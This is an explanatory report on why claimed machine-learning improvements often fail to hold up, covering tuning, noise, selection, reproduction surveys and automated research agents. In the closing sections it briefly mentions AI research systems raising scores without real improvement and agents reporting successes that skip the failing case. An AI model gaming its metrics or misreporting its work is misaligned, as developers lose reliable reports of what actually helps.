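A small test can miss a gain that is large at greater scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more compute to increase model size much faster than training text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate. Assuming the 2022 advice is right, Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the benefit of switching to it. The formula gives a speedup of 1.01 for a training run of 10^19 arithmetic operations, too small for a team comparing the two policies to notice, but 1.2 for 10^20 and 3.7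 for 1.3 × 10^22, a typical large budget in 2023.

The total of 3,360 is very uncertain because it comes from extending the curves to budgets tens of thousands of times larger than those in the experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held fixed where the team had data. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better hyperparameters might narrow the gap between LSTMs and transformers or change how it grows.

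*Algorithmic progress in language models* also provides evidence against their view, since allowing the exponents to change over time had a negligible effect. But that analysis used published results from many models, which differ in too many ways to isolate one change. The controlled comparison is therefore better evidence about LSTMs and transformers, though it is less informative about the many other changes developers have made.

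*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favored large models but suggests another reason. Researchers had growing amounts of compute, so they may have looked for methods that make good use of it. If so, they might have found more improvements for small models had they tried. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise treats the pattern as only weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to future progress.

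### How a scaling ladder reduces both errors

A scaling ladder replaces the single small test with a series of larger and larger ones:

1. At the smallest size, the developer tunes the new method and the baseline thoroughly.
2. The developer trains both at several larger sizes, using a rule to adjust the hyperparameters.
3. The developer checks whether the gap between them grows, holds steady or shrinks.
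4. If the trend is promising, the developer compares them once more at the largest affordable size, and checks the result against the trend.

The trend helps avoid both kinds of error. In the invented example, the new method's lead falls from 3% at *s* = 1 to 0.7% at *s* = 10, so it may soon disappear. If the labels were swapped, the new method would be behind but catching up, which would be a reason to keep testing it.

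Researchers call the second step hyperparameter transfer. Some researchers define the settings so that the best values stay the same as the model grows. Others fit a curve to the best values at small sizes and extend it to larger ones, as Wen and colleagues did for optimizers. A poor transfer method can hide most of a real gain, as Qiu and colleagues found with Muon.

Small models need far more tuning than researchers usually give them if they are to predict the loss of larger ones, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026). The team trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen hyperparameters, and tried to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. They could not fit a reliable scaling law with 4 or 16 hyperparameter combinations per model size. With 64 they got a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one.

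They found that larger models are less sensitive to the choice of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. This may explain why many researchers consider small models a poor guide, since a method may have lost a small test only because nobody found its best settings. The finding also adds to the doubt about Gundlach and colleagues' exponents, because they tried eight learning rates per size and left most other settings fixed.

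Lourie and colleagues then tried to settle, using only small models, whether a transformer should normalise its vectors before or after each block. The original transformer did it after. Later designs do it before, which researchers took about three years to accept as better. In hundreds of runs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, the newer arrangement was easier to tune and improved faster with size. When the team extended the curves to much larger models, the newer arrangement stayed ahead if both curves were assumed to level off at the same floor, but the older one eventually won if each was allowed its own.

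The researchers chose the newer arrangement by weighing all of this evidence, but they already knew what the field had concluded. A stronger test would be to predict the result for a new method before anyone had trained it at a large size.

### What a ladder can miss

Noise limits how far one can extrapolate a trend. Suppose the developer in the invented example has results only for *s* = 1 and *s* = 10, and the second gap is wrong by half a percent, or about 0.004 in loss. The predicted crossing then moves from 21 to as low as 12 or as high as 49. An error of 1.5% in the new method's favor would move it to about 6,000. Lourie and colleagues saw the same problem in real data. They fitted scaling laws to separate samples of their runs, and the fits agreed near the tested sizes but differed widely far beyond them.

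Predictions from a ladder also depend on the trend continuing beyond its largest model. HybridNorm did well at 1.2 billion parameters but collapsed at three billion, which no smooth curve would predict. A ladder also can't measure abilities that its models are too small to have, such as the reasoning in which MiniMax's mixed design fell short.

Some problems appear only in a later stage of training. When MiniMax began reinforcement learning on its M1 model after pretraining, it discovered that linear attention was very sensitive to rounding errors. A series of pretraining runs at increasing model sizes would not have included this stage.

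Changes to the training data are difficult for a different reason. Lourie and colleagues assume that models with the same loss have about the same abilities, which holds only when the models train on the same data. A developer who changes the data has to compare task scores instead, and small models' scores are often poor predictors of larger models' scores.

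## Why do so many claimed improvements fail?

An improvement can be real in a small model and still disappear in a larger one. In many other failures, the original experiment gave no good evidence of an improvement at any size. Some of the reasons come from how researchers publish, but most would also affect a developer that never published.

### Unequal tuning

The winner of a comparison can depend on how many settings the researcher tries. Suppose a simple method scores 38% with any settings, while a complex one scores 40% with one setting in ten and 35% with the rest. The best score from *n* random trials of the complex method averages 40 − 5 × 0.9^*n* percent, which is 37.0% for 5 trials, 38.3% for 10 and 39.4% for 20. The simple method will therefore probably win if the researcher tries only a few settings, and the complex one will probably win if they try many.

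In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) found that which of two real models did better depended on how many settings were tried. They trained logistic regression and a neural network to grade the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale, and tried 50 random settings for each. Logistic regression did better on average with fewer than ten trials, and the neural network did better with more. They could estimate the expected best score for any smaller number of trials from the same 50 results, without repeating the search, because the probability that all *n* trials score *v* or less is the probability that one trial does, raised to the power *n*.

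*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) criticises this estimator because its estimates are too low when *n* is close to 50. The estimator in effect draws results with replacement, and 50 such draws miss the best result 36% of the time. This bias should have less effect on the switch at about ten trials.

In another experiment, Dodge and colleagues compared three ways of representing words in a classifier. When the whole search took less than two hours, GloVe, a set of word vectors that needs little compute, worked best. With six hours to a day, adding vectors from a pretrained network called ELMo worked better, and with ten days, training ELMo further as well was better still. An earlier paper had recommended leaving ELMo unchanged, but that was the best choice only for the middle budget.

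Readers can rarely check for this problem. Dodge and colleagues sampled 50 experimental papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. About three-quarters gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the range of values searched.

Giving both methods the same number of tuning trials does not guarantee a fair comparison. One method may have more settings that matter, and researchers already know good ranges for the settings of popular methods. An unequal comparison can still be informative when the new method beats a baseline that received more tuning, because tuning the new method further would not reverse the result.

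### Random variation

Results are especially noisy when researchers use reinforcement learning to train simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used one algorithm, TRPO, to train a simulated robot to run. They repeated the training ten times with the same settings and averaged the runs in two groups of five. A standard test found a "significant" difference between the groups (p = 0.0016), although the runs differed only in their random seeds.

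The example shows that such a result can happen but not how often, because the paper reports only one of the 126 ways to split this robot's ten runs into two groups of five. Still, *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how often noise leads to a wrong decision. They measured the noise in five tasks involving images, text and proteins, then simulated comparisons between methods. In one common kind, the researcher runs each method once and accepts the new one if it wins by some margin. Bouthillier and colleagues set this margin at about 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of one method's results, to match the average published improvement.

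When methods are compared on single runs, some useless ones pass and most modest improvements fail. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.41σ, so a new method that is no better than the old one passes about 8% of the time. A method with a true advantage of 0.95σ, enough to win three out of four head-to-head runs, passes only about 23% of the time. The simulations gave similar results, with about 10% false acceptances and 75% false rejections.

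Averaging more runs does not help much if the margin required to accept an improvement stays the same. With 50 runs of each method, false acceptances fell below 5%, but false rejections rose to about 90% because most real gains were smaller than the 2σ margin. Bouthillier and colleagues reduced false rejections to 30%, with about 5% false acceptances, by counting how often the new method won in paired runs.

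Many researchers change only the starting values of the parameters between runs. That leaves out larger sources of variation, above all the choice of examples for training and testing. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the tuning procedure added about as much variation as the starting values did. They also found that 100 runs with different starting values were at best as precise as two complete repetitions with new data splits and new tuning. All 100 runs shared one data split and one set of tuned hyperparameters, so a lucky choice of either would have affected every run.

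These tasks were small, and the choice of training examples probably matters less for a language model trained on billions of tokens. But a test with only a few hundred questions is noisy for a model of any size.

### Choosing the best of many noisy results

Noise is a bigger problem when someone picks the best of many results. Suppose 20 methods are equally good and a researcher runs each once. With bell-shaped noise, the best score will be, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean by luck alone. The figure rises to 2.5 for 100 methods and 3.2 for 1,000.

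Zhao and colleagues estimated the noise at 0.21 percentage points. With that much noise, the best of 19 useless changes to the transformer would usually appear to gain about 0.4 points.

Statistical tests have the same weakness. The 62% chance of at least one false success among 19 comparisons is 1 − 0.95^19, which assumes that the tests are independent. Comparing every method with the same baseline runs breaks that assumption. It lowers the 62% somewhat, but a baseline that scores low by chance can then produce several false successes at once.

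Selection also exaggerates improvements that are real. Suppose the true effects of a set of changes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The expected true gain is then one-fifth of the observed gain, because 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 1/5. A change that appears to add 0.5 points will add 0.1 on average when someone tests it again. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it happens even if every researcher is honest and careful.

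Researchers can easily select lucky results without noticing. A researcher who tries 20 settings for a new method and one for the baseline is comparing the best of 20 runs with a single run, which would favor the new method even if the settings made no difference. Some selection is more deliberate. Henderson and colleagues say it was not uncommon for papers to report only the top few runs, and *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several well-known codebases included code to search for the best seed.

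Automated search can repeat the problem on a larger scale. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines searches for better prompts and programs. If a search keeps using the same test questions, the winning prompt or program's score may not match its performance on new ones.

Researchers can also choose which tests to report. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that a method may look superior because of the choice of benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined ten public leaderboards and compared pairs of leading models. He called a comparison fragile if the model with the better average failed any of three checks:

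- It won on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Its average lead was more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the lead across tasks.
- More than 20% of the tasks would have to be removed to reverse the ranking.

Between 39% and 75% of comparisons were fragile, depending on the leaderboard. For one set of forecasting models and datasets, the rate was 62% with absolute errors and 75% with squared errors, which give large mistakes more weight.

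A fragile lead may not be due to luck, since a model that is much better at a few tasks can also be better on average. Oh's comparison also used finished models rather than claims in papers, so it shows how much room researchers have to choose a favorable test, but not how often they do so.

### Fit to the original codebase

Two programs that supposedly implement the same algorithm can give very different results. Henderson and colleagues ran three public versions of TRPO on the running robot, with the same network and hyperparameters. The original code earned an average reward of 1,939, while the other two earned 834 and 205. The standard errors ranged from 140 to 317, so noise is unlikely to explain the gap between the highest and lowest. The versions differed in details that papers often leave out, such as the optimizer for one part of the system.

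An inventor who used the weakest version of TRPO as a baseline could report a huge improvement without improving on the original code. A new method may also depend on the codebase it was developed in, because the inventor keeps whatever works with that codebase's defaults, such as its initialisation and normalisation. The gain may disappear in a codebase with different defaults, much as HybridNorm's advantage depended on the initialisation.

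Narang and colleagues conjectured that this may be why so many of the modifications that helped in their 2021 transformer retest came from the codebase the retest used.

### Bugs and leaked test data

A bug is more likely to survive in the baseline than in the new method. Researchers will look for the cause if their new method scores badly, but a low baseline score is what they hoped to see. The DeepSpeed bug fits this pattern, since it weakened the supervised baseline but not the new methods compared with it.

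Leaked test data accounted for most of machine learning's apparent wins in the civil war studies. Leaks are hard to rule out for language models too, because their training text may include published test questions. A developer who loosens a data filter might let in more of those questions and wrongly credit the higher score to better data. Tests can also contain errors. Gema and colleagues, cited by Oh, found mistakes in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and showed that correcting them changed the ranking of models.

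Mathematical errors can spread in the same way as faulty code. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe one such error in a 2020 OpenAI paper about training models to summarise text. The OpenAI paper gave a formula for how far a model's answers shift when a developer generates several and keeps the best. It presented the formula as exact, but the formula gives only an upper limit, and the true value can be much lower. Several later studies relied on the formula, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of no attempt to recheck those studies' results.

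### What publishing rewards

Researchers need publications, and a paper that reports a clear improvement is easier to publish than one that reports none. Oh found that the share of accepted papers claiming "state-of-the-art" results in their abstracts often exceeded 30% at major AI conferences. He argues that authors who describe their results more cautiously are at a disadvantage, and that conferences do not penalise claims that go beyond the evidence.

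Researchers have known about these problems for years. Dodge and colleagues cite two critiques from 2018. In one, Lipton and Steinhardt complained that papers credited new designs with gains that came from tuning. In the other, Sculley and colleagues recommended keeping a time-stamped record of results throughout a project, so readers could see how many attempts came before the reported success.

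Correcting a published mistake brings little reward. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that the baseline used to evaluate a new optimizer had been badly tuned, but posted the finding only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. They also point out that reviewers have only a few weeks to check a submission, and that NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, received over 27,000 submissions in 2025. They propose that conferences create a separate track for refutations and critiques, with its own peer review.

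Much of this evidence is anecdotal, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and none of these studies measured how many failed claims are due to incentives. Incentives plausibly make the other causes worse, because a researcher who wants to report an improvement has less reason to tune the baseline or run another seed.

Weakly tested ideas can also be worth publishing. A poor experiment can still draw attention to a good method, which other people can test later. The improved activations and normalisation in today's language models were once among many proposed changes to the transformer. Thorough testing also takes a lot of compute. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours for their most complete procedure on the five tasks, compared with 21 for a version that tuned only once. If every paper had to meet the higher standard, researchers with little compute would publish fewer ideas.

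This argument works only if somebody does the later tests and other researchers hear about them. In reinforcement learning, that took a long time. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2021 reassessment in which Agarwal and colleagues covered more than 16 prominent papers, some six years old, and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had claimed.

### Which causes any developer would face

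A company or an AI system that tests changes for its own use does not need to impress reviewers. This removes some causes of failure, leaves others in place, and reverses one.

| Cause | In published research | When a developer tests its own changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for bold claims | Strong | Weak, unless people or AI systems earn credit for each adopted change |
| Favorable choice of benchmark | Helps a paper get accepted | Has no benefit, but can happen by accident |
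| Unequal tuning | Usually favors the new method | May favor the existing one |
| Random variation | Present | Present |
| Selection | Grows with the number of attempts | Grows with the number of candidates |
| Fit to one codebase | The gain may disappear elsewhere | Harmless until the codebase changes |
| Bugs and leaks | Present | Present |

Inside a company, a new idea can be at a disadvantage because the existing system may have had years of tuning, while the new idea gets a few runs. The likely mistake is then to reject a change that would have helped. A gain that depends on one codebase is less of a problem for a developer that uses only that codebase. But each change the developer adopts alters the conditions for the next, as Khatri and colleagues found with more precise arithmetic.

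Selection of chance results is likely to become a bigger problem as research becomes more automated. A team of people might test 20 ideas, while an AI system might test 1,000. Even if none of the 1,000 helped, about 50 would still pass a test at the 5% level. An AI system might also find ways to raise its score without improving the model.

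## What is the base rate, and how far can it be trusted?

In the retests described so far, between none and about a third of the claimed improvements beat the baseline, depending mostly on how large a gain counted as a pass. Researchers have also run broader surveys of whether outsiders can reproduce published results, which is an easier test. Pass rates in those surveys range from under a tenth to more than four-fifths.

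### The retests side by side

Two of the retests appear twice in the table because their data support both an easier and a harder test.

| Retest | Set of claims | Test applied | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues | 51 variants of the transformer | Lower final loss than the baseline | 15 of 51 (29%) |
| Narang and colleagues | The same 51 | Lower loss and better scores on all four tasks | 6 of 51 (12%) |
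| Zhao and colleagues | 19 newer changes to the transformer | Better task scores by more than the noise | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same 19 | The same, with a correction for 19 comparisons | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 alternatives to AdamW | A speedup of about 2, the usual published claim | 0 of 10 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | 6 ways to speed up training | Clearly better than the baseline after 24 hours | 0 of 6 |
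| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 12 neural recommendation methods that the team could reproduce | Better than simple, tuned methods | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Rheude and colleagues | 19 ways to combine kinds of data | More likely than not to beat the baseline by over 1% | 0 of 19 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 7 models given further reinforcement learning | Robustly better than the starting model | 1 of 7 (14%) |
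| Limozin and colleagues | 5 mixed training methods | Higher average mathematics score than the corrected baseline | 0 of 5 |

Adding up the rows gives a pass rate of 18% with the easier transformer tests and 8% with the harder ones. Neither figure means much, because the tests have different standards for passing. An optimizer with a speedup of 1.3 times fails in Wen and colleagues' row but would pass a test that required only some gain.

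The rows also count different things. Narang and colleagues' 51 variants make up 40% of the total, and three of their six winners (GeGLU, ReGLU and SwiGLU) are versions of one idea. Most of the mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues checked relied on the same faulty baseline, so their row is closer to one or two independent failures than to five.

The same change can pass one retest and fail another. GeGLU passed in 2021 but made no difference in 2026, when Zhao and colleagues added it to a transformer that already used SwiGLU, a close relative. The failure rate therefore depends on the baseline, and it tends to rise as the baseline incorporates the best ideas.

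### How many changes really help

The share of changes that pass a test also differs from the share that really help, because tests make mistakes. If a share π of the changes help, then:

pass rate = π × (chance that a helpful change passes) + (1 − π) × (chance that a useless change passes)

Suppose 15% of changes pass a test. If the test passes 80% of helpful changes and 5% of useless ones, then π, the share of changes that help, is 13%. But the single-run comparison that Bouthillier and colleagues studied passes only about 23% of modest real improvements, along with 8% of useless changes. With that test, the same 15% pass rate would put π at 47%.

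Zhao and colleagues' corrected test probably missed some helpful changes in this way, since six of the seven changes that beat the baseline at 3 billion parameters had failed the test at 1.2 billion.

### Rebuilding papers by hand

Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to implement the methods in 255 papers without looking at the original code (*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, 2019). He counted a paper as reproduced if his program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He was lenient about speed, and would accept a 300-fold speedup as confirming a claimed 700-fold one. He reproduced 162 of the papers, or 63.5%.

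The other 36.5% may still be correct. Raff rarely suspected a false result, and he blamed most of his failures on unclear notation, missing steps and unstated hyperparameters. One successful attempt took 4.5 years of intermittent work, so some of the failed attempts might have succeeded with more time.

Raff's rate could be too low or too high. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, he calls it a lower bound, because specialists might succeed where he did not. He reproduced none of the papers he tried on fairness or Bayesian methods, though he does not think those fields are irreproducible. But many of the 255 papers he tried described well-known algorithms that other people had already rebuilt, which would push the rate up. He also never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, so his survey is a poor guide to research on large language models.

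In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, then dropped eight that needed data or hardware they could not get. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22.

| Outcome | Code and data available | Only data available |
|---|---|---|
| Every completed experiment agreed | 5 | 1 |
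| Some agreed | 1 | 4 |
| None agreed | 1 | 5 |
| No result | 0 | 5 |

The team reproduced half of the papers it attempted, counting partial agreement. The rate was 86% with the original code and 33% without it, but the sample was so small that the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 42–100% and 12–62%. Some of the successes are also based on very little evidence. For one paper, the team completed only one of ten experiments.

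These papers had a median of 1,666 citations, and Gundersen and colleagues expect less famous work to do worse. The time limit, however, makes the results look worse, because it stopped the team from finishing the experiments in all but three papers.

The reproduction rate can be low even when the code is available. Gundersen and colleagues cite three studies, not all of them about machine learning, in which researchers ran the released code and could repeat 25%, 26% and 32% of the results. Their own rate of 86% includes partial successes and papers for which they wrote missing code.

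### Coding agents at one conference

In 2026, two projects used AI agents to repeat experiments from papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In one, SAI Labs, co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, examined the 168 papers that ICML chose for talks from 23,918 submissions. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the method. The agents listed each paper's claims, downloaded any code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with the published ones. They completed 105 reproductions, though only 104 of the papers had released code.

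The agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight papers, and more than 40% in 34. Huxiu gives these counts out of 105 papers, while Inc. Russia and Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* give them out of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims. Eight papers is 8% of 105 and 9% of 92, so the choice of total hardly matters.

Much of the shortfall came from experiments that the agents never finished. The median score was 28–30% over all claims, but 42–50% when SAI excluded experiments that the agents did not run, stopped early or lacked the hardware for. If those medians are directly comparable, a third or more of the typical paper's claims went untested. Cost was one obstacle, as SAI estimated that a full rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median paper, over $100,000 for 17 papers and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive. Four papers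 depended on models that providers had since withdrawn.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran a much larger public event on papers from the same conference. Participants used coding agents to test papers claim by claim and published logbooks of the results, which an automated judge graded (Hugging Face, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026). In 19 days, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. These figures come from a third-party summary of the company's own account, Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*.

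| Outcome | Share of the 2,226 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 12% (266 papers) |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 11% (242 papers) |

These categories overlap. If "contested" means that teams disagreed about a claim, then nearly half of the papers in the 23% had at least one team that disagreed. Some apparent falsifications turned out to be wrong on review. Others held up, including ones that identified a flawed theorem and a program whose loss function differed from the paper's. Some authors had begun to make corrections.

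The scoring rules affected the results too. According to Hugging Face (2026), a full reproduction or a full falsification earned two points, a small-scale ("toy") reproduction earned one, and an inconclusive result earned none. Participants therefore had a reason to prefer claims they could settle with little effort. They could also replace a paper's language model with a similar open one and still earn full marks, unless that model was the paper's own contribution.

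Some of the toy tests had little to do with the original claim. One claim tested in Ighomena's *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* was that a system for recommending AI agents would also work on an unfamiliar marketplace. The test consisted of five mathematics problems, of which a language model solved four.

The two leading participants verified far more claims than SAI did. The leader verified 91% of the claims attempted and ProCreations, in second place, verified 83%, according to a commenter who recounted the public records in reply to a post by ProCreations. Nobody appears to have reviewed these figures. SAI's median was about 30% for papers from the same conference, tested in the same year by the same general method. Most of that gap must come from the choice of claims and the standard of proof, since SAI's papers were, if anything, better.

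### What an agent's failure shows

An agent can fail to reproduce a claim because the experiment never ran, the agent made a mistake, the paper left out a detail, or the claim is false. Only the last is evidence against the claim, but a single failure rate counts all four together.

The commenter found 405 claims in 240 papers that one team had verified and another had falsified. One was a mathematical result claimed to hold for a range of values, including the endpoint. ProCreations' agent tested the endpoint, and the result failed there. Another agent tested values inside the range, saw a mismatch near the endpoint, and attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each supported its own conclusion. ProCreations' test was the better one here, so an agent that reports success may not have tested the case where the claim fails.

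An example from astronomy shows how easily a sound analysis can give a different result. The Russian article *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты и всё* (2026) describes a study in which researchers used AI agents to repeat published work. For one paper, they ran 12 prespecified versions of the analysis and got distances from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one version matched the published value of about 2.70. The match depended on a correction stated in the paper, but the agents did not recognise why it mattered until they saw its effect. If the researchers had tried only one of the other versions, they would have recorded a failure.

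Some failures are more informative because they don't depend on the agent's skill. SAI found a paper that claimed to train only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but its authors had trained 6.31% in the model they released. A reader can confirm that mismatch without running the experiment.

Neither kind of survey tests whether an improvement holds up in a fair comparison. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could reproduce 7 of 18 recommendation methods (39%), but only one of those seven beat simple methods.

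### Biases in both directions

Researchers seldom retest a random sample of claims, and tend to choose fields they already suspect or papers that have become prominent. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a privacy paper that won an award at ICML 2022 and then drew a public challenge. A retest that overturns a whole field also attracts more attention than one that confirms it. Both effects make the published failure rate too high. Smaller corrections can make it too low if they never reach a published paper. For example, the person who discovered a badly tuned optimizer baseline posted about it only on Twitter.

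Fixed recipes, simplified versions of new methods and too few runs to detect small gains also push the failure rate up.

Other biases make the failure rate too low, at least as an estimate for ideas in general. Inventors discard ideas that fail in their own tests before publishing, and reviewers reject some of the rest. Retesters usually exclude more methods, such as those whose code does not work. Most retests also stopped at small models, so they could not catch changes that fail only in larger ones.

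These biases don't simply cancel out, because they apply to different questions. The retests probably overstate how often published changes fail to bring any real gain under good conditions, and probably understate how often a laboratory's raw ideas would fail to help.

### Experiments inside software companies

Software companies provide evidence about ideas that have not been filtered by publication. In an online controlled experiment, or A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or a changed one, then compares what the two groups do. The person proposing the change may still be too optimistic, but the company will act on the result and loses money if the result is wrong.

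Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's experimentation team, and his colleagues reported that about a third of the ideas tested there improved the measure they targeted, about a third made no significant difference, and about a third made things worse. Zhao and colleagues' uncorrected results for the transformer split in almost the same proportions, although that may be coincidence.

Success rates are lower for products that companies have already optimised heavily. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) gives rates of about 15% at Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search. These are also pass rates, so they include some changes that were wrongly accepted and exclude some small gains that went undetected.

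A change to a web page is very different from a change to an optimizer, so these figures don't apply directly to machine learning. They do weaken the explanation that machine learning improvements fail mainly because of rewards for publishing. If that were true, companies testing changes for their own use should see most of their ideas work, and they don't.

### Why a field can advance while most claims fail

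A failure rate counts every change equally, but the size of the gains can vary widely. Suppose researchers test 100 changes to a training method. Eighty-five bring no gain, 14 each give a speedup of 1.02, and one gives a speedup of 3. If developers adopt only the 15 that work, and the gains multiply, the total speedup is 1.02^14 × 3, or about 4, even though 85% of the changes failed. The change with the largest speedup accounts for about 80% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

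In Gundlach and colleagues' estimates for language models, which are very uncertain, most of the gain came from one change, the move from LSTMs to transformers. Companies have also seen single changes produce large gains. Kohavi has described a small change to how Bing displayed advertisement headlines that raised the search engine's revenue by 12%, after managers had put it off for months.

The example depends on developers rejecting most of the changes that fail. If 25 of the 85 failures each made training 2% less efficient, and developers adopted all 100 changes, the total speedup would fall from 4x to about 2.4x. Developers do seem to be selective, since they have adopted few of the published changes to the transformer.

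### A range for each kind of test

The evidence supports a separate range of failure rates for each test, shown in the table. The ranges are judgments based on the studies above rather than statistical intervals.

| What counts as success | Share that fails | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Released code gives the published result with little repair | 65–75% of papers | Three studies cited by Gundersen and colleagues |
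| Someone rebuilds the method without the original code | 35–70% of papers | Raff; Gundersen and colleagues |
| The change shows some gain in one common test | 65–90% of changes | Narang and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues; company experiments |
| The change clearly beats a strong baseline, after corrections or on several measures | 85–100% of changes | Both transformer retests; recommendation, data fusion and reasoning |
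| An optimizer delivers about the speedup that its inventors claimed | 90–100% of optimizers | Wen and colleagues |

The first two ranges include many sound papers with poor documentation, so they are weak evidence of whether improvements are real. For the third, the true share of changes that bring no gain is probably near the lower end, or even below it, because single runs miss small improvements. The last range needs the most care, since an optimizer that falls short of a claimed twofold speedup may still save a fifth of the training tokens.

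In the retests by Rheude and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, and in Microsoft's experiments, between 15% and 35% of changes measurably worsened results.

There is too little evidence to give a range for how often improvements fail at larger scale. Zhao and colleagues' retest and Magnusson and colleagues' comparisons of training data both increased model size less than tenfold. Leading developers make much larger jumps, and the failure rate over those could be quite different.

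## How often do improvements found by automated research systems hold up?

When an AI system searches for improvements, most of its ideas will probably fail. Failed ideas waste compute, but false reports of success do more lasting harm.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, an AI agent kept between 3% and 11% of the changes it tried, depending on the account. Researchers who retested other agents' reported gains found that some disappeared and others were real but smaller than first thought. There is hardly any public evidence on whether such gains hold up in large models.

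### Architecture search and its random rival

Automated searches for improvements are older than today's language models. In neural architecture search, a researcher lists possible parts and connections for a network. A program picks a combination, trains that network, and uses the network's score to decide what to try next.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) compared leading search methods with random search, which picks from a set of possible network designs without learning from earlier results. Random search was competitive with them on two standard benchmarks, one for text and one for images. A good result from an automated search may therefore come more from the set of designs, or from the number of networks trained, than from the search method. Gains from architecture search can also fail to hold at larger scale, as the Evolved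 Transformer's did.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

A language model can search more freely, because it can rewrite the training program instead of choosing from a menu. Researchers set it up as an agent, meaning that it can run programs and act on the results. The agent then repeats a loop:

1. It reads the training code and the results of earlier experiments.
2. It edits the code.
3. It trains a small model and measures the score.
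4. It keeps the edit if the score has improved, and otherwise restores the old code.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a short program that runs this loop. According to Fortune (2026), he let an agent work on a small language model for two days, and it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model. According to Blockchain News' *Karpathy’s Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training* (2026), the small model had 12 layers and the larger one 24, and the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

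Another account gives 276 experiments and 29 kept changes, with the same 11% gain. BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* presents these as the totals for the two-day run. But the website Garry's List attributes them to a run that Karpathy had decided to continue, so they may be an interim count. In that case, the number of kept changes fell from 29 to 20 as the experiments continued. Perhaps Karpathy or the agent dropped some, or only about 20 also helped the larger model.

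We can't tell from either count how many of the kept edits really helped. Suppose that none of the 700 edits had any effect, and that the agent kept each edit that beat the best score so far. Edit number *k* would have a 1/(*k* + 1) chance of being kept, because it would have to be the luckiest of *k* + 1 equally good runs, including the original. Adding these chances for all 700 edits gives an average of about 6 kept edits.

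More useless edits pass by luck once there are some real gains, because each real gain replaces a very lucky best score with an ordinary one that is easier to beat. With three large gains spread evenly among 697 useless edits, about 19 useless edits would also pass, making 22 in all. In practice, many edits do harm and are less likely to pass than useless ones, so probably fewer than 19 would pass by luck. Still, a list of 20 kept edits could include many that do nothing.

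The test on the larger model is better evidence, if Karpathy did not choose the 20 changes by trying them on that model first. It suggests that the changes help as a group, though not that each one does. The larger model is still tiny by leading developers' standards, since it trains in under two hours.

Volunteers later connected more than 80 agents, which ran over 2,300 experiments in four days. One agent measured the noise by training with 100 different seeds. BestHub puts this noise at about 0.002 bits per byte, a form of the loss, and warns that many reported gains may be just noise. For example, a group of changes, mostly to the initialisation, gained about 0.004. If 0.002 is the standard deviation, about 8% of single comparisons between equally good methods would show a gain that large. Halving the batch size and doubling the number of steps gained 0.007, which would happen by luck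 in less than 1% of such comparisons, though thousands of experiments would still produce some gains that large by luck.

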